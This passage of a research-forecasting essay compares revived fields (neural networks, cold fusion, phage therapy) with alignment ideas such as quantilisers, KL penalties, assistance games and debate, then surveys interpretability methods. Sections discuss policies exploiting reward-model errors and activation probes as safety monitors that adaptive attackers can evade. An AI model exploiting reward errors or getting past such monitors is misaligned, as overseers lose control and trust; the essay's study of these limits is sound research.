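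Olazaran argues that the book did not compel this reading, and that the critics won because they had stronger allies, including the main military funder of AI. In his theory of science, people can always interpret evidence in more than one way, so he would probably have reached a similar conclusion about any dispute. His interviews support a more modest account, in which technical failure drove people out of the field and the book discouraged others from entering it. The failure of two groups at the same problem was good evidence that it was hard, but only weak evidence that it had no solution.

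### Two returns

A few people kept working on neural networks in the 1970s, many of them in Europe and closer to brain science than to AI. Geoffrey Hinton started in Edinburgh in 1972, when the approach was "in disrepute", according to Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth*. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train networks with hidden units. Backpropagation works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how much each connection contributed, then changes each connection's weight slightly to reduce the error. Researchers now had the training rule they had lacked, and many returned to neural networks.

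The second lull in neural network research came when backpropagation disappointed researchers. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, recall that networks with many layers, which should have given the best results, were very difficult to train. The networks needed far more labelled data and computing power, but many researchers decided instead that the task was too hard. As late as about 2012, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and colleagues on the grounds that a neural network offered no insight into how to design a vision system.

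During this lull Hinton had steady support from CIFAR, a Canadian research institute. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) dates this support from 1987. In a 1992 article Hinton predicted that "sooner or later" many new applications of neural networks would become feasible. He was right, but a funder expecting results within ten years would have been disappointed. In 2004 CIFAR accepted a proposal from Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others for a new programme on how brains and machines learn, which reportedly cost about $10 million over ten years. LeCun was also an early member. The programme's first summer school, in 2005, had 28 participants.

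In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network with 60 million adjustable weights in a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Each program could name five categories per photograph, and theirs missed the right one 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. They had trained the network on 1.2 million labelled images for five to six days, using two graphics processors (GPUs), chips developed largely for video games.

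*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Training a neural network takes huge numbers of simple multiplications that can run in parallel. Ordinary processors (CPUs) run instructions largely one after another and lose time fetching data, whereas GPUs do many multiplications at once. In 2012, researchers at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

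Hooker's argument fits the second lull much better than the first. The experiments that ended the first lull were tiny and did not need GPUs. Until then, the field had lacked a training rule and people willing to look for one. Her argument is also hard to test, as she partly concedes, because nobody can rerun history with different chips. Supporters of almost any failed idea could say that the right hardware does not exist yet.

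It is also unclear how much difference CIFAR made, and Sandusky's article is the institute's own account. The programme probably helped keep a small group of specialists together. But companies would have built GPUs without it, and Dan Cireşan and colleagues, who were not in Hinton's group, were training networks on them by 2010. Neural networks would probably have returned without the programme, perhaps a few years later and in another country.

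### Would more money have helped in 1975?

Two former ONR officials told Olazaran that they doubted more money would have saved the perceptron. Marshall Yovits thought a large machine would have been "pointless". Marvin Denicoff had heard many researchers ask for just one more year and one more million dollars. Both men had some reason to defend their old office, but they were probably right about the machine. Rosenblatt had described training extra layers as a theoretical problem, which more hardware would not have solved.

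A small grant for the training rule could have achieved more. In the early 1970s Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, worked out a form of backpropagation. He told Olazaran he had shown it to Minsky in 1970 or 1971, and that Minsky had found it unpromising. Minsky remembered Werbos and the idea, which he had not considered practical. Werbos also says his thesis committee did not think using it to train perceptrons was enough for a doctorate, so his 1974 thesis applied the method to political forecasting. In 1981 he proposed a neural network project to Charles Smith, then his superior at MIT. Smith turned him down, but later helped fund the group that made backpropagation popular. Rumelhart said he had not known of Werbos's work.

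Papert said the experiments of the 1980s could have run "with ease" in 1970, while Minsky thought the machines were perhaps too slow and expensive. Papert wanted to show that the new results were nothing special, so he had a reason to make them sound easy. Still, the experiments were small enough for a personal computer of the 1980s, so a university with a good machine could probably have run them ten years earlier. A grant to Werbos in 1975 might have brought the first return forward by several years, perhaps as many as eleven.

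No grant could have produced the 2012 result in 1975. According to Hooker, processors became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010. At a thousandth of the speed, the six days of training would have taken more than 16 years, even without accounting for the slower machines of 1975 or the extra advantage of GPUs. There was also no World Wide Web from which to collect a million photographs. Several groups built special hardware for neural networks in the late 1980s and 1990s but found too few customers to continue, so an earlier revival might not have led companies to build suitable chips sooner.

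The lull of the 1970s was therefore partly a mistake. Researchers were right to stop building bigger single-layer machines, but wrong to treat the case against multilayer networks as settled. A funder in 1975 could have learned from a 1961 review what multilayer networks lacked, and offered modest grants to anyone with a plausible training rule. Choosing the right applicant would have been harder, because Minsky was one of the obvious experts to ask.

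By the 2000s a careful observer had more evidence. Researchers had started training neural networks on GPUs by 2004, and the chips were getting faster every year. But Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes scepticism about CUDA, the 2006 platform that opened one company's GPUs to other uses, and little early interest in ImageNet, the photograph collection behind the 2012 contest.

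### Cold fusion

In 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced that they had seen signs of nuclear fusion after running a current through palladium in water rich in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Other laboratories could not reproduce the effect, and most scientists dismissed the claim within months. Reviews by the US Department of Energy found no good evidence for it.

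Cold fusion never went fully dormant by publication counts. Believers kept working, with their own journal and more than 20 international conferences. But the field lost the attention of mainstream laboratories, and Google paid to bring some of it back. From 2015 the company spent about $10 million, according to Silicon Republic's *Google gives up on taboo cold fusion dream after spending $10m*. About 30 graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and staff scientists took part, at three universities, the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and Google.

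The organisers had reason to suspect that the old verdict was premature. In the 1990s Michael McKubre's group at SRI International had reported excess heat only when it packed palladium with hydrogen beyond a threshold. If the failed replications had stayed below that threshold, they could have missed a real effect, as Palmer's stain had missed the bacteria in the stomach. The new team studied how to load metals with hydrogen, built calorimeters to measure any excess heat, and used a plasma device at Berkeley to look for the neutrons that fusion gives off.

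*Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues, *Nature*, 2019) reported no evidence of cold fusion but did not rule it out. Curtis Berlinguette, who led the team, explains in Discover Magazine's *What Is Cold Fusion?* that heavily loaded palladium is unstable and hard to hold steady long enough for reliable measurements.

The more likely the project was to detect a real effect, the more its failure should lower confidence in cold fusion. An observer who had given cold fusion a 1% chance of being real, and the project a 50% chance of detecting it if it was, would lower the 1% to about 0.5%. If the project could hardly ever create the right conditions, the estimate should barely change. A funder who wants a clear answer should therefore ask before paying whether the experiment can reach the conditions that supporters say are necessary.

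The team had also published nine peer-reviewed papers by 2019 and learned more about metals that hold a lot of hydrogen. In *Has the case for fusion gone cold*, Ball thinks a later *Nature* paper vindicated the team's view that hydrogen in palladium could lead to new and even useful science, whether or not cold fusion exists. These by-products count, but $10 million spent on almost any competent laboratory work would produce some papers. A funder mainly interested in metals and hydrogen could have paid for that research directly.

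An observer in 2015 could have known that no one had a reproducible cold fusion experiment and that no new theory or instrument had removed the original difficulty, so the sensible forecast was another negative result. The project may still have been a reasonable bet for a rich company, since cheap fusion would be worth an enormous amount. Google spent roughly as much on cold fusion as CIFAR reportedly spent on its neural network programme, and CIFAR's success alone doesn't show which bet was wiser at the time.

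### Phage therapy

Doctors have used phages, viruses that attack bacteria, for more than a hundred years, but those in the West largely gave them up once antibiotics became available. A phage usually attacks only certain strains of one kind of bacterium, so doctors may need to match it to the patient's infection, whereas one antibiotic can treat many infections. Antibiotics were more convenient, and their success left little reason to find out how well phages worked.

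Phage therapy revived as bacteria became resistant to antibiotics. *Approaching the post-antibiotic era*, a review of current practice, counts only a handful of phage trials on the main US register before the early 2010s. Researchers have registered more than 50 since 2010, more than two-thirds of them with start dates after 2020.

The results are much less impressive than the activity. *Regulation of phage therapy medicinal products*, which covers trials up to October 2025, finds that no sufficiently large and well-designed randomised trial has shown that phages work. Most published randomised trials with at least 20 patients failed to show a sufficient benefit. In one of the more encouraging trials, 24 people with chronic ear infections received a single dose of either phages or a placebo. *Phage Therapy* reports that the patients who got phages improved significantly and that their bacterial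 counts fell faster.

*Phage as a prospective arsenal against superbugs* (2026) brings together several of the other results. Researchers stopped a trial in 27 patients with infected burns because the phages cleared bacteria more slowly than the comparison treatment. In a trial on urinary infections, phages did no better than rinsing the bladder with a placebo, but neither did antibiotics, so the trial may have been poor at detecting any treatment's benefit.

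The most promising result comes from a series of 100 patients who received phages chosen for their own infections, 77.2% of whom improved. The series had no comparison group, and many of the patients might have improved without phages. The benefit was 70% smaller in patients who did not also take antibiotics. This suggests that phages may be more useful as an addition to antibiotics than as a replacement, but the evidence is weak because the doctors did not assign antibiotics at random.

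Tailored treatments may well work better than fixed mixtures, which are easier to test. A funder could pay for a randomized trial comparing tailored phages plus antibiotics with antibiotics alone. Such trials are expensive, and commercial support for them is fragile. The French company Phaxiam was running a placebo-controlled trial for infected artificial joints, with 64 planned participants, when it collapsed financially. According to *Advancing the management of prosthetic joint infections*, the trial's future is very uncertain.

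An observer during the lull could have foreseen that interest in phages would return, because antibiotic resistance was already spreading and doctors would need alternatives. Whether phages would work was much harder to foresee, because the greater need gave people a reason to run trials but did not make the treatment more effective.

### What had changed

Researchers returned to neural networks when new tools, first a training rule and then fast chips and large collections of labelled images, removed an obstacle. For cold fusion, nothing important had changed except that someone was willing to pay. For phage therapy, the need had changed. A new tool can make both revival and success more likely if it removes the obstacle that stopped the work. A new need makes revival more likely but is weak evidence about success. If nothing has changed, a new attempt mainly checks whether the old verdict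 was sound, and it is most useful when the original tests were poor.

Impact measures may be both more practical and more needed than before, since Overman and Bayati have a version that is easier to compute and AI agents can now do real damage while carrying out a task. Only the easier computation is relevant to whether the method can work.

It is easier to identify the tool that made an idea possible after the idea has succeeded. Cold fusion hasn't succeeded, and its supporters can still say that a way to keep palladium loaded with deuterium is yet to come. Before an attempt, a forecaster should therefore name the obstacle and the evidence that would show it has been removed.

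Three cases chosen because they ended differently can't show how often each ending occurs. Larger collections of examples are also biased, because people remember successful revivals. Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* (2023) describes how Peyton Rous found in 1911 that a filtered extract from a chicken's tumour could give another chicken cancer. Few scientists saw why this mattered until the 1950s, when others isolated a virus that causes leukaemia in mice. Rous won a Nobel Prize in 1966. Because the article is about neglected work that later became famous, it leaves out work that stayed neglected.

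The bias can be large. Suppose researchers return to 100 abandoned ideas and ten succeed. If historians write about 80% of the successes but only 5% of the failures, readers will find eight successes and four or five failures. They would conclude that nearly two-thirds of such attempts succeed, rather than one in ten.

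## Why publication counts mislead in alignment research

Nobody disputes that most researchers once gave up on neural networks and cold fusion. In alignment research, it is often hard to tell whether people have abandoned an idea at all. In 2026 a user of an AI safety forum asked which alignment ideas the field had "approximately" abandoned, and suggested six:

- **Impact measures**, the penalties on large side effects described earlier.
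- **Quantilisers**, which choose at random among fairly good actions instead of always taking the best one.
- **Market making**, in which one AI system predicts what a person will conclude about a question and another looks for arguments that would change that conclusion.
- **STEM AI**, which learns only science and engineering, so that it knows little about people.
- **Microscope AI**, in which people study what a trained model has learned instead of letting it act.
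- **Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL)**, in which a machine has to work out what a person wants while the person helps it learn.

The list covered what people seemed to have stopped doing, whether or not they were right to stop, but several people disputed it. One argued that market making was no more abandoned than better-known ways of supervising advanced AI, since all of them are hard to get working. Two thought that microscope AI was still alive or would return. Another agreed that researchers had largely dropped CIRL, but thought it was basically the right idea. On quantilisers, someone argued that AI developers had unintentionally used something very similar for years, a standard penalty in language model training.

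### How a quantiliser works

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisers in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises the work, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make money on the stock market. If the most profitable strategy happens to crash the market, an agent that always takes the best action will crash it. A quantiliser works differently:

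1. It starts from a base distribution p, which gives each possible action a probability, such as how likely a trusted person would be to take it.
2. It ranks the actions by how well they serve the goal.
3. It keeps the best actions, up to a total base probability of q, and picks one of them at random in proportion to p.

Each action it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the others become impossible. If c(a) is the harm done by action a, which can be zero but not negative, then

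expected harm = Σ p_q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q)·Σ p(a)·c(a)

where p_q(a) is the probability that the quantiliser takes action a. Suppose a trusted person would cause a disaster one time in a million. With q = 0.01, the quantiliser will cause one at most one time in ten thousand, even if every disastrous action is in the top 1%. The designers don't need to know which actions are disastrous.

*when to use quantilization*, a forum post, calls the idea "one of the best innovations in AI safety so far" and notes that it has received little attention. The post also gives two more of Taylor's results. Any strategy that can make an action more than 1/q times as likely has a worse guarantee, and the quantiliser does best on the stated goal among strategies within that limit.

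The guarantee is most useful when the effects designers overlooked can only be bad. If they could be enormously good or bad, the only strategy with any guarantee is to copy the base distribution. If the possible harm is small, always taking the best action may work better. Copying is also best when the top actions are only slightly better than ordinary ones, because a smaller q then allows more harm for little gain.

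The limit also weakens quickly over a series of decisions. If an agent quantilises each of three successive choices with q = 0.01, a harmful sequence can become a million (100³) times as likely as under the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises other doubts. It is unclear where a trusted distribution would come from, and lowering q may seem to improve performance until the agent suddenly fails. A quantiliser that could modify itself would have no particular reason to remain one.

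None of this refutes the bound, and some researchers built on it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some situations. In the simplest version, the agent explores everywhere, then randomly picks a place with a high observed reward and stays there. It does nearly as well as possible if only a small fraction of places have a corrupted reward.

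### The KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model trained on people's ratings scores a language model's answers. The reward model makes mistakes, so developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the original language model. They then maximise

average of r(x) − β·KL(π‖p)

where r(x) is the reward for answer x, p is the original model's distribution of answers, π is the new model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an average measure of how much π differs from p:

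KL(π‖p) = Σ π(x)·ln(π(x)/p(x))

The best possible π is proportional to p(x)·e^(r(x)/β). *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) derives this formula, with β in place of 1/β. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) interprets the formula as an application of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

The method does resemble a quantiliser. Both start from a distribution that people have some reason to trust and shift probability towards high-scoring outputs. Neither produces an output that has zero probability under the original distribution. Lowering q or β moves either method from imitation towards maximisation.

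However, a quantiliser limits how much more likely each single action can become, whereas the KL penalty only limits the average divergence. As an invented example, suppose a million actions are equally likely under the base distribution, and one of them is disastrous. The reward model mistakenly gives the disastrous action the highest reward and gives all the others the same lower one. The chance of disaster is then:

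| Reward advantage of the disastrous action | With the KL penalty | With a quantiliser, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 5β | 0.015% | 0.01% |
| 10β | 2.2% | 0.01% |
| 15β | 77% | 0.01% |
| 20β | 99.8% | 0.01% |

Replacing the penalty with a strict limit on divergence would not restore the guarantee. Every action this quantiliser can choose is 100 times as likely as under the base distribution, so its divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. Another agent with the same divergence could choose the disastrous action 38% of the time, as long as it otherwise followed the base distribution.

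Best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the original model and keeps the one with the highest reward, is closer to a quantiliser. An answer can win only if the model draws it, so best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as it was under the original model. With n = 100, the chance of disaster in the example is again about one in ten thousand. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes best-of-n as a strong baseline for alignment. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (October 2026) examines when best-of-n comes close to the best result that a limit on KL divergence allows. Someone looking for current work on quantilisers could easily miss both papers, since neither has the word in its title.

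The forum reply also claimed that the field arrived at the KL penalty by accident, because models trained without it produced nonsense. Korbak and Perez confirm part of this, finding that maximising reward alone makes a language model collapse into a degenerate distribution. But *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the penalty's main purpose as limiting the consequences of errors in the reward model, which is very close to Taylor's aim.

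Reviews of the field don't show the connection between quantilisers and the KL penalty either. Quantilisers would belong under what Arb Research calls "mild optimisation", in which an AI system aims for a good enough result rather than the best one. Arb's 2025 review lists four outputs in that category, and none is about the KL penalty. The *shallow review of technical ai safety 2024* put *Catastrophic Goodhart* in a general category for adjusting models' outputs. The 2022 thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* treats quantilisers formally in an appendix, where a search of titles would not find it.

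### When the penalty fails

Kwa and colleagues split the reward into an answer's true value and an error. They proved that the KL penalty can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls only slowly as their size grows. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t², so that errors above 10,000 occur once in a hundred million answers. A model that gives such an answer once in a thousand times raises its average reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the original model of only about 0.01. Its answers may be no better than before, despite the much higher reward.

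If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true value, loosening the penalty does lead to better answers. To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text for each type of test on random inputs, and 16,000 sequences from a chat model. Most results looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high reward. The best text they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would bring the divergence to about 13, for almost no gain in reward.

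This is reassuring about those two models, but both were fairly small, and Kwa and colleagues think that errors in practice are probably related to true value. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has. They also proved that when errors are heavy-tailed, accepting only answers above a very high reward threshold doesn't improve true value. A quantiliser with a very small q does much the same thing, so with such errors it would keep its limit on harm but gain nothing from optimising.

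Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, found a different weakness. The original language model imitates people, and in unfamiliar situations even a good imitator's predictions are uncertain. It therefore gives some probability to actions that no trusted person would ever take, and an agent trained for reward can take them while diverging little from the original model. They prove that after an unprecedented event, some policy gets nearly the maximum reward while its divergence stays below a limit. That limit depends mainly on the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the event. More training data hardly helps, because there are always simple events that haven't happened yet.

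Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model with a KL penalty towards Mixtral, an open model. The trained model exploited the probability that Mixtral still gives to simple behaviour. The researchers call the results bad but not catastrophic. The same weakness affects quantilisers. If the imitator gives disasters a chance of one in a thousand in some new situation, instead of one in a million, the bound on the quantiliser's chance of disaster at q = 0.01 rises from one in ten thousand to one in ten. Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with one that asks for help when it is uncertain, but nobody yet knows how to compute it efficiently enough to test.

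Developers might also stop using the penalty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a language model trained without it exploited an ordinary reward model. With a reward model designed to underestimate uncertain answers, however, training without the penalty gave better results than training with it. According to the forum reply, the protection can also be lost if developers train in several stages and measure divergence only from the previous stage, because the model can then drift a long way from where it started.

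Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models were trained with a KL penalty towards a purely predictive model. Companies publish too little about their training to show whether that is still true. Either way, developers already have the general idea of staying close to a trusted distribution, so a funder who wants to revive quantilisers would do most good by paying for practical ways of limiting each harmful action, or for better base distributions.

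### Assistance games, impact measures and debate

CIRL treats a person and a machine as players in a two-player game. Both do well when the person's goals are met, but only the person knows them, so the machine has a reason to watch, ask questions and accept correction. According to one forum reply, CIRL declined because it was hard to make robust to false assumptions. If the machine is wrong about how people's behaviour reflects their goals, it can confidently infer the wrong goals.

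Work on CIRL now mostly uses the name "assistance games". Arb Research lists five outputs under that heading for the year to November 2025, including *AssistanceZero*, on solving such games at a larger scale, and *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. The second keeps the goal of helping people but drops the reward inference that gave CIRL its name, so whether it counts as a continuation depends on how one defines the direction.

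The 2025 review has no heading for impact measures, and a title search for "impact" or "side effects" would miss one of the most relevant new papers, Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026).

Debate has the opposite problem. In AI safety via debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them, in the hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. Publication counts make the direction look active. Arb Research lists six outputs under debate for 2025, and five papers with "debate" in their titles under a heading about using existing models to align others, though the two lists may overlap. The five papers include a new procedure for debates, a study of whether debate helps people assess controversial claims, and a sketch of how debate could support a formal argument that a system is safe.

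Yet the forum reply that defended market making listed debate among the methods that nobody has really got working. The count of eleven papers would be the same whether they showed steady progress towards a working method or described why the method doesn't work.

### What the publication record leaves out

Alignment researchers do much of their arguing in forum posts, which citation databases mostly leave out. Market making, for example, was a single post. Researchers can discuss and refine a direction this way for years while it receives almost no citations, and the reasons for abandoning it may exist only in a comment.

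Publication counts also under-represent company work. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on what it calls iterative alignment (adjusting models' outputs during training), and it lists 18 research outputs for them. It estimates that more than 100 people work on attacks that test current models' safety, and it lists 57 research outputs for them. By these figures, the second group produced about 16 times as many research outputs per person. The staffing estimates are very rough, since the 2024 edition put iterative alignment at more than 1,000 people, but no plausible correction would make paper counts a good measure of effort. Arb also notes that much of OpenAI's public safety work now appears in its system cards, reports of about 60 pages that accompany new models. A paper count would treat each card as a single item or leave it out.

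Publication counts also miss work when researchers use different names for it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, uses the term "amplified oversight" for methods of supervising AI with the help of AI. Many other researchers call this "scalable oversight". Someone who searched for only one of these terms could conclude that a company had lost interest in work it was still funding.

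In AI, even old papers that people remember now receive a smaller share of citations. In *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, Nguyen and Eger (2024) examined about 300,000 arXiv papers from 15 fields. In the four AI fields, the average age of cited works fell from above 12 years in 2013 to below 7 in 2022. In language processing alone, it fell from 10.9 to 6.2 years. Over the same period, it rose from 14.9 to 17.2 years in the study of partial differential equations, a branch of mathematics.

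In *Forgotten Knowledge*, Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023) studied about 71,500 papers on language processing. About 62% of the works cited were from the previous five years, and citations to a typical paper halved about every four years after their peak. If citations to an alignment paper followed this pattern and peaked at 40 in 2018, it would receive about 10 in 2026. A forecaster should compare a direction's citations with this kind of decline rather than with its best year.

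Researchers disagree about the cause. Nguyen and Eger think AI papers cite newer work because knowledge in the field goes out of date faster. But *Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) found a turn towards recent work in many other fields too. Adjusting for the growing number of papers only reduced the decline in citing older work in language processing from 12.8% to 10.4%. Wahle and colleagues suggest that pressure to publish and the rapid spread of papers online may contribute. Neglect is evidence of low value if old work is out of date, but very weak evidence if people are just reading less of it. In that case, someone who does read it has a better chance of finding a useful idea.

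### Whether the field selects easy problems

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* that publication counts are biased towards easy problems. He imagines two newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors people rely on. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is making no progress and moves to another area. Bob works on debate and produces small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Bob and the funders can see that he has results, but they can't easily measure whether those results will matter.

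This effect could be strong. Suppose 50 people start on each problem, and each year 80% of those remaining leave the hard one while 20% leave the easy one. After three years, about 26 people are still working on the easy problem and probably nobody is working on the hard one, even if the hard problem is much more important. Wentworth adds that many newcomers avoid the hardest part of a problem almost by reflex. He would recruit people with the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist, because he thinks they are more likely to find a way to approach the hard part.

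Wentworth's argument gives a good reason not to treat a quiet direction as worthless, but it doesn't show that the busy ones are. For that he relies on arguments made elsewhere, and he concedes that the easy problems may turn out to be the right ones. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), which is not a reply to him, argues that as models have become more capable, they have also become better aligned by several measures, including how well they follow their written specifications, though not fast enough to match the rising stakes. If so, some of the tractable work is helping. Wentworth could answer that better behaviour in today's models doesn't remove the obstacles he expects with much more capable ones.

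Wentworth's own example, extracting latent knowledge, also only partly fits his account. Selection alone would have left the field empty, but in 2025 Arb Research listed nine outputs on the problem and estimated that the equivalent of 20 to 40 people were working on it full time. Some of those researchers may be studying an easier version of the problem, as Wentworth would expect, but we can't tell from the number of outputs.

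### The yearly reviews as data

For anyone tracking alignment directions, the yearly shallow reviews are probably the best substitute for a citation database, because they include forum posts and sort research by its purpose. For the 2025 edition, the Shallow Review team collected all arXiv papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, every paper by about 120 known safety researchers, posts from two forums, several people's link collections and a year of Twitter posts. A language model helped filter more than 3,000 links, and people then went through the results and sorted them into about 70 agendas. Ten friends reviewed the draft, and the team asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

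The reviews can show that somebody was publicly working on an idea in a given year, and often who they were and who paid them. They are much weaker evidence that nobody was working on it, because the team spent only about two hours on each entry in 2025 and about one hour the year before. The team uses only public information and admits that the reviews mostly capture work that is easy to turn into a paper. It also warns that the omission of a paper or researcher is not strong evidence about relevance. The search would probably miss a roboticist who revived impact measures unless the paper used one of the three phrases.

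The list of publications can also contain errors. A reader from AE Studio, a company listed in the 2025 review, found that all three of the company's outputs had invented titles, although the links led to real work. A listed criticism did not exist. The reader suspected that a language model had made these errors, and the list now has the correct titles.

Comparing one year with the next is harder still, because the team redraws the categories each time. The main division in 2024 was between controlling AI systems and understanding them, but in 2025 it was between methods that look inside a model and methods that do not. A heading can disappear while the work continues under another one. To measure a trend, a forecaster would have to re-sort each year's papers under one fixed description, such as "limits how far a system moves from trusted behaviour". This is feasible for 2025 because the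 team has published its code and about 3,300 candidate links, including those it rejected.

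## Older interpretability methods and what became of them

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network represents and computes internally. Several of its methods drew heavy criticism long enough ago that we can now see what happened to them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces such work back to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that units inside a network could learn recognisable features. Saliency maps, linear probes, influence functions and sparse coding are all older than today's chatbots, and their histories differ enough to be useful to a forecaster.

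### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most affected a network's output, usually as bright spots on an image. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if one pixel changed slightly. For the function

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

the gradient is (w₁, w₂). With weights of 3 and 0.1, the map would be bright at the first input and almost dark at the second. Methods of this general kind had some early success. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* recalls that in 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new one to find a better image classifier.

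The two-input example comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned. The researchers made a map for a trained network, then made another after replacing some or all of the weights with random numbers. Random weights contain nothing learned, so a map that hardly changes cannot be showing what the network learned. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels and checked whether the map again hardly changed.

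*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as popular methods that failed. Both discard negative values as the gradient passes back through the network. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) explains that even a simple edge detector can draw coherent outlines unrelated to the model's decision, so the methods' maps could look convincing without explaining that decision.

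The result was evidence against particular methods more than against the whole approach. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified responds to randomised weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) then questioned the test. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the right answer, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed. Passing is also limited evidence, because nobody knows what the correct map for a given decision looks like.

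Partial refutation therefore best explains why researchers lost confidence in saliency maps, but the maps never went dormant. A careful reader in 2018 could have predicted that people would keep using the plainer gradient methods, but not as easily that the test would stay in use longer than some of the methods it was built to check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* applies the test to a new image model as a routine check, and researchers have since used the same idea against sparse autoencoders.

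### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read one piece of information from a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. To build one, researchers run the network on labelled examples, record the activations x at one layer, and fit weights w and a constant b so that

p = σ(w·x + b)

is close to 1 for examples with the label and close to 0 for the rest. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Alain and Bengio introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), and found that classes became steadily easier to separate in deeper layers. Barez and colleagues describe a boom in probing between 2016 and 2019, when researchers catalogued grammar, meaning and much else in language models' activations.

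One doubt about probes was that they might learn the task themselves instead of finding the answer in the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed checking this with labels that the network could not have learned, such as a random tag for each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. Suppose one probe scores 97% on grammar and 92% on random tags, while another scores 96% and 70%. The second is slightly less accurate on grammar, but its score is much stronger evidence that the network encodes grammar. In the paper's part-of-speech tests, linear probes were more selective than multilayer probes of similar accuracy.

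Even a selective probe can show only that information is present in the activations, not that the network uses it.

Neither doubt matters much when a probe is used only for detection. A company that screens requests for help with cyberattacks needs to detect them reliably and with little computation, whether or not the model itself uses the information the probe reads. Probes add very little computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports accuracy comparable to that of medium-sized language models acting as monitors, with about a millionth of the computation.

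*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind probes that Google DeepMind now runs on its public models. The main difficulty was long inputs. A basic probe averages its scores over all tokens, the word fragments a model reads. As an invented example, suppose 50 harmful tokens score +4 each, harmless ones score −1 each, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above zero. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is 1.5, but in one of 10,000 it is about −0.98, so the probe misses the attack. The new probes instead use the highest-scoring tokens, or the highest average over a short stretch of text.

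The best of these probes were about as accurate as Gemini models prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending a Gemini model the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain reduced errors further, although the margins of error were wide. Attackers who keep adapting their prompts can still get through. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) also combines probes with other classifiers. *Undercurrent* (2026) is software that runs probes on live traffic and can stop a response before the next token.

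Probing returned because companies screening vast numbers of conversations could use it for detection rather than explanation. In 2019 an observer could have seen that the criticism of probing applied to explanation and hardly at all to detection, but predicting the revival would also have required foreseeing that companies would soon do so much screening. A sensible forecast would have been that if monitoring became a large expense, somebody would probably try probes.

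### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. Koh and Liang brought the idea from statistics to deep learning in 2017. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) gives the formula for the influence of a training example zᵢ on a test example z:

I(zᵢ, z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(zᵢ)

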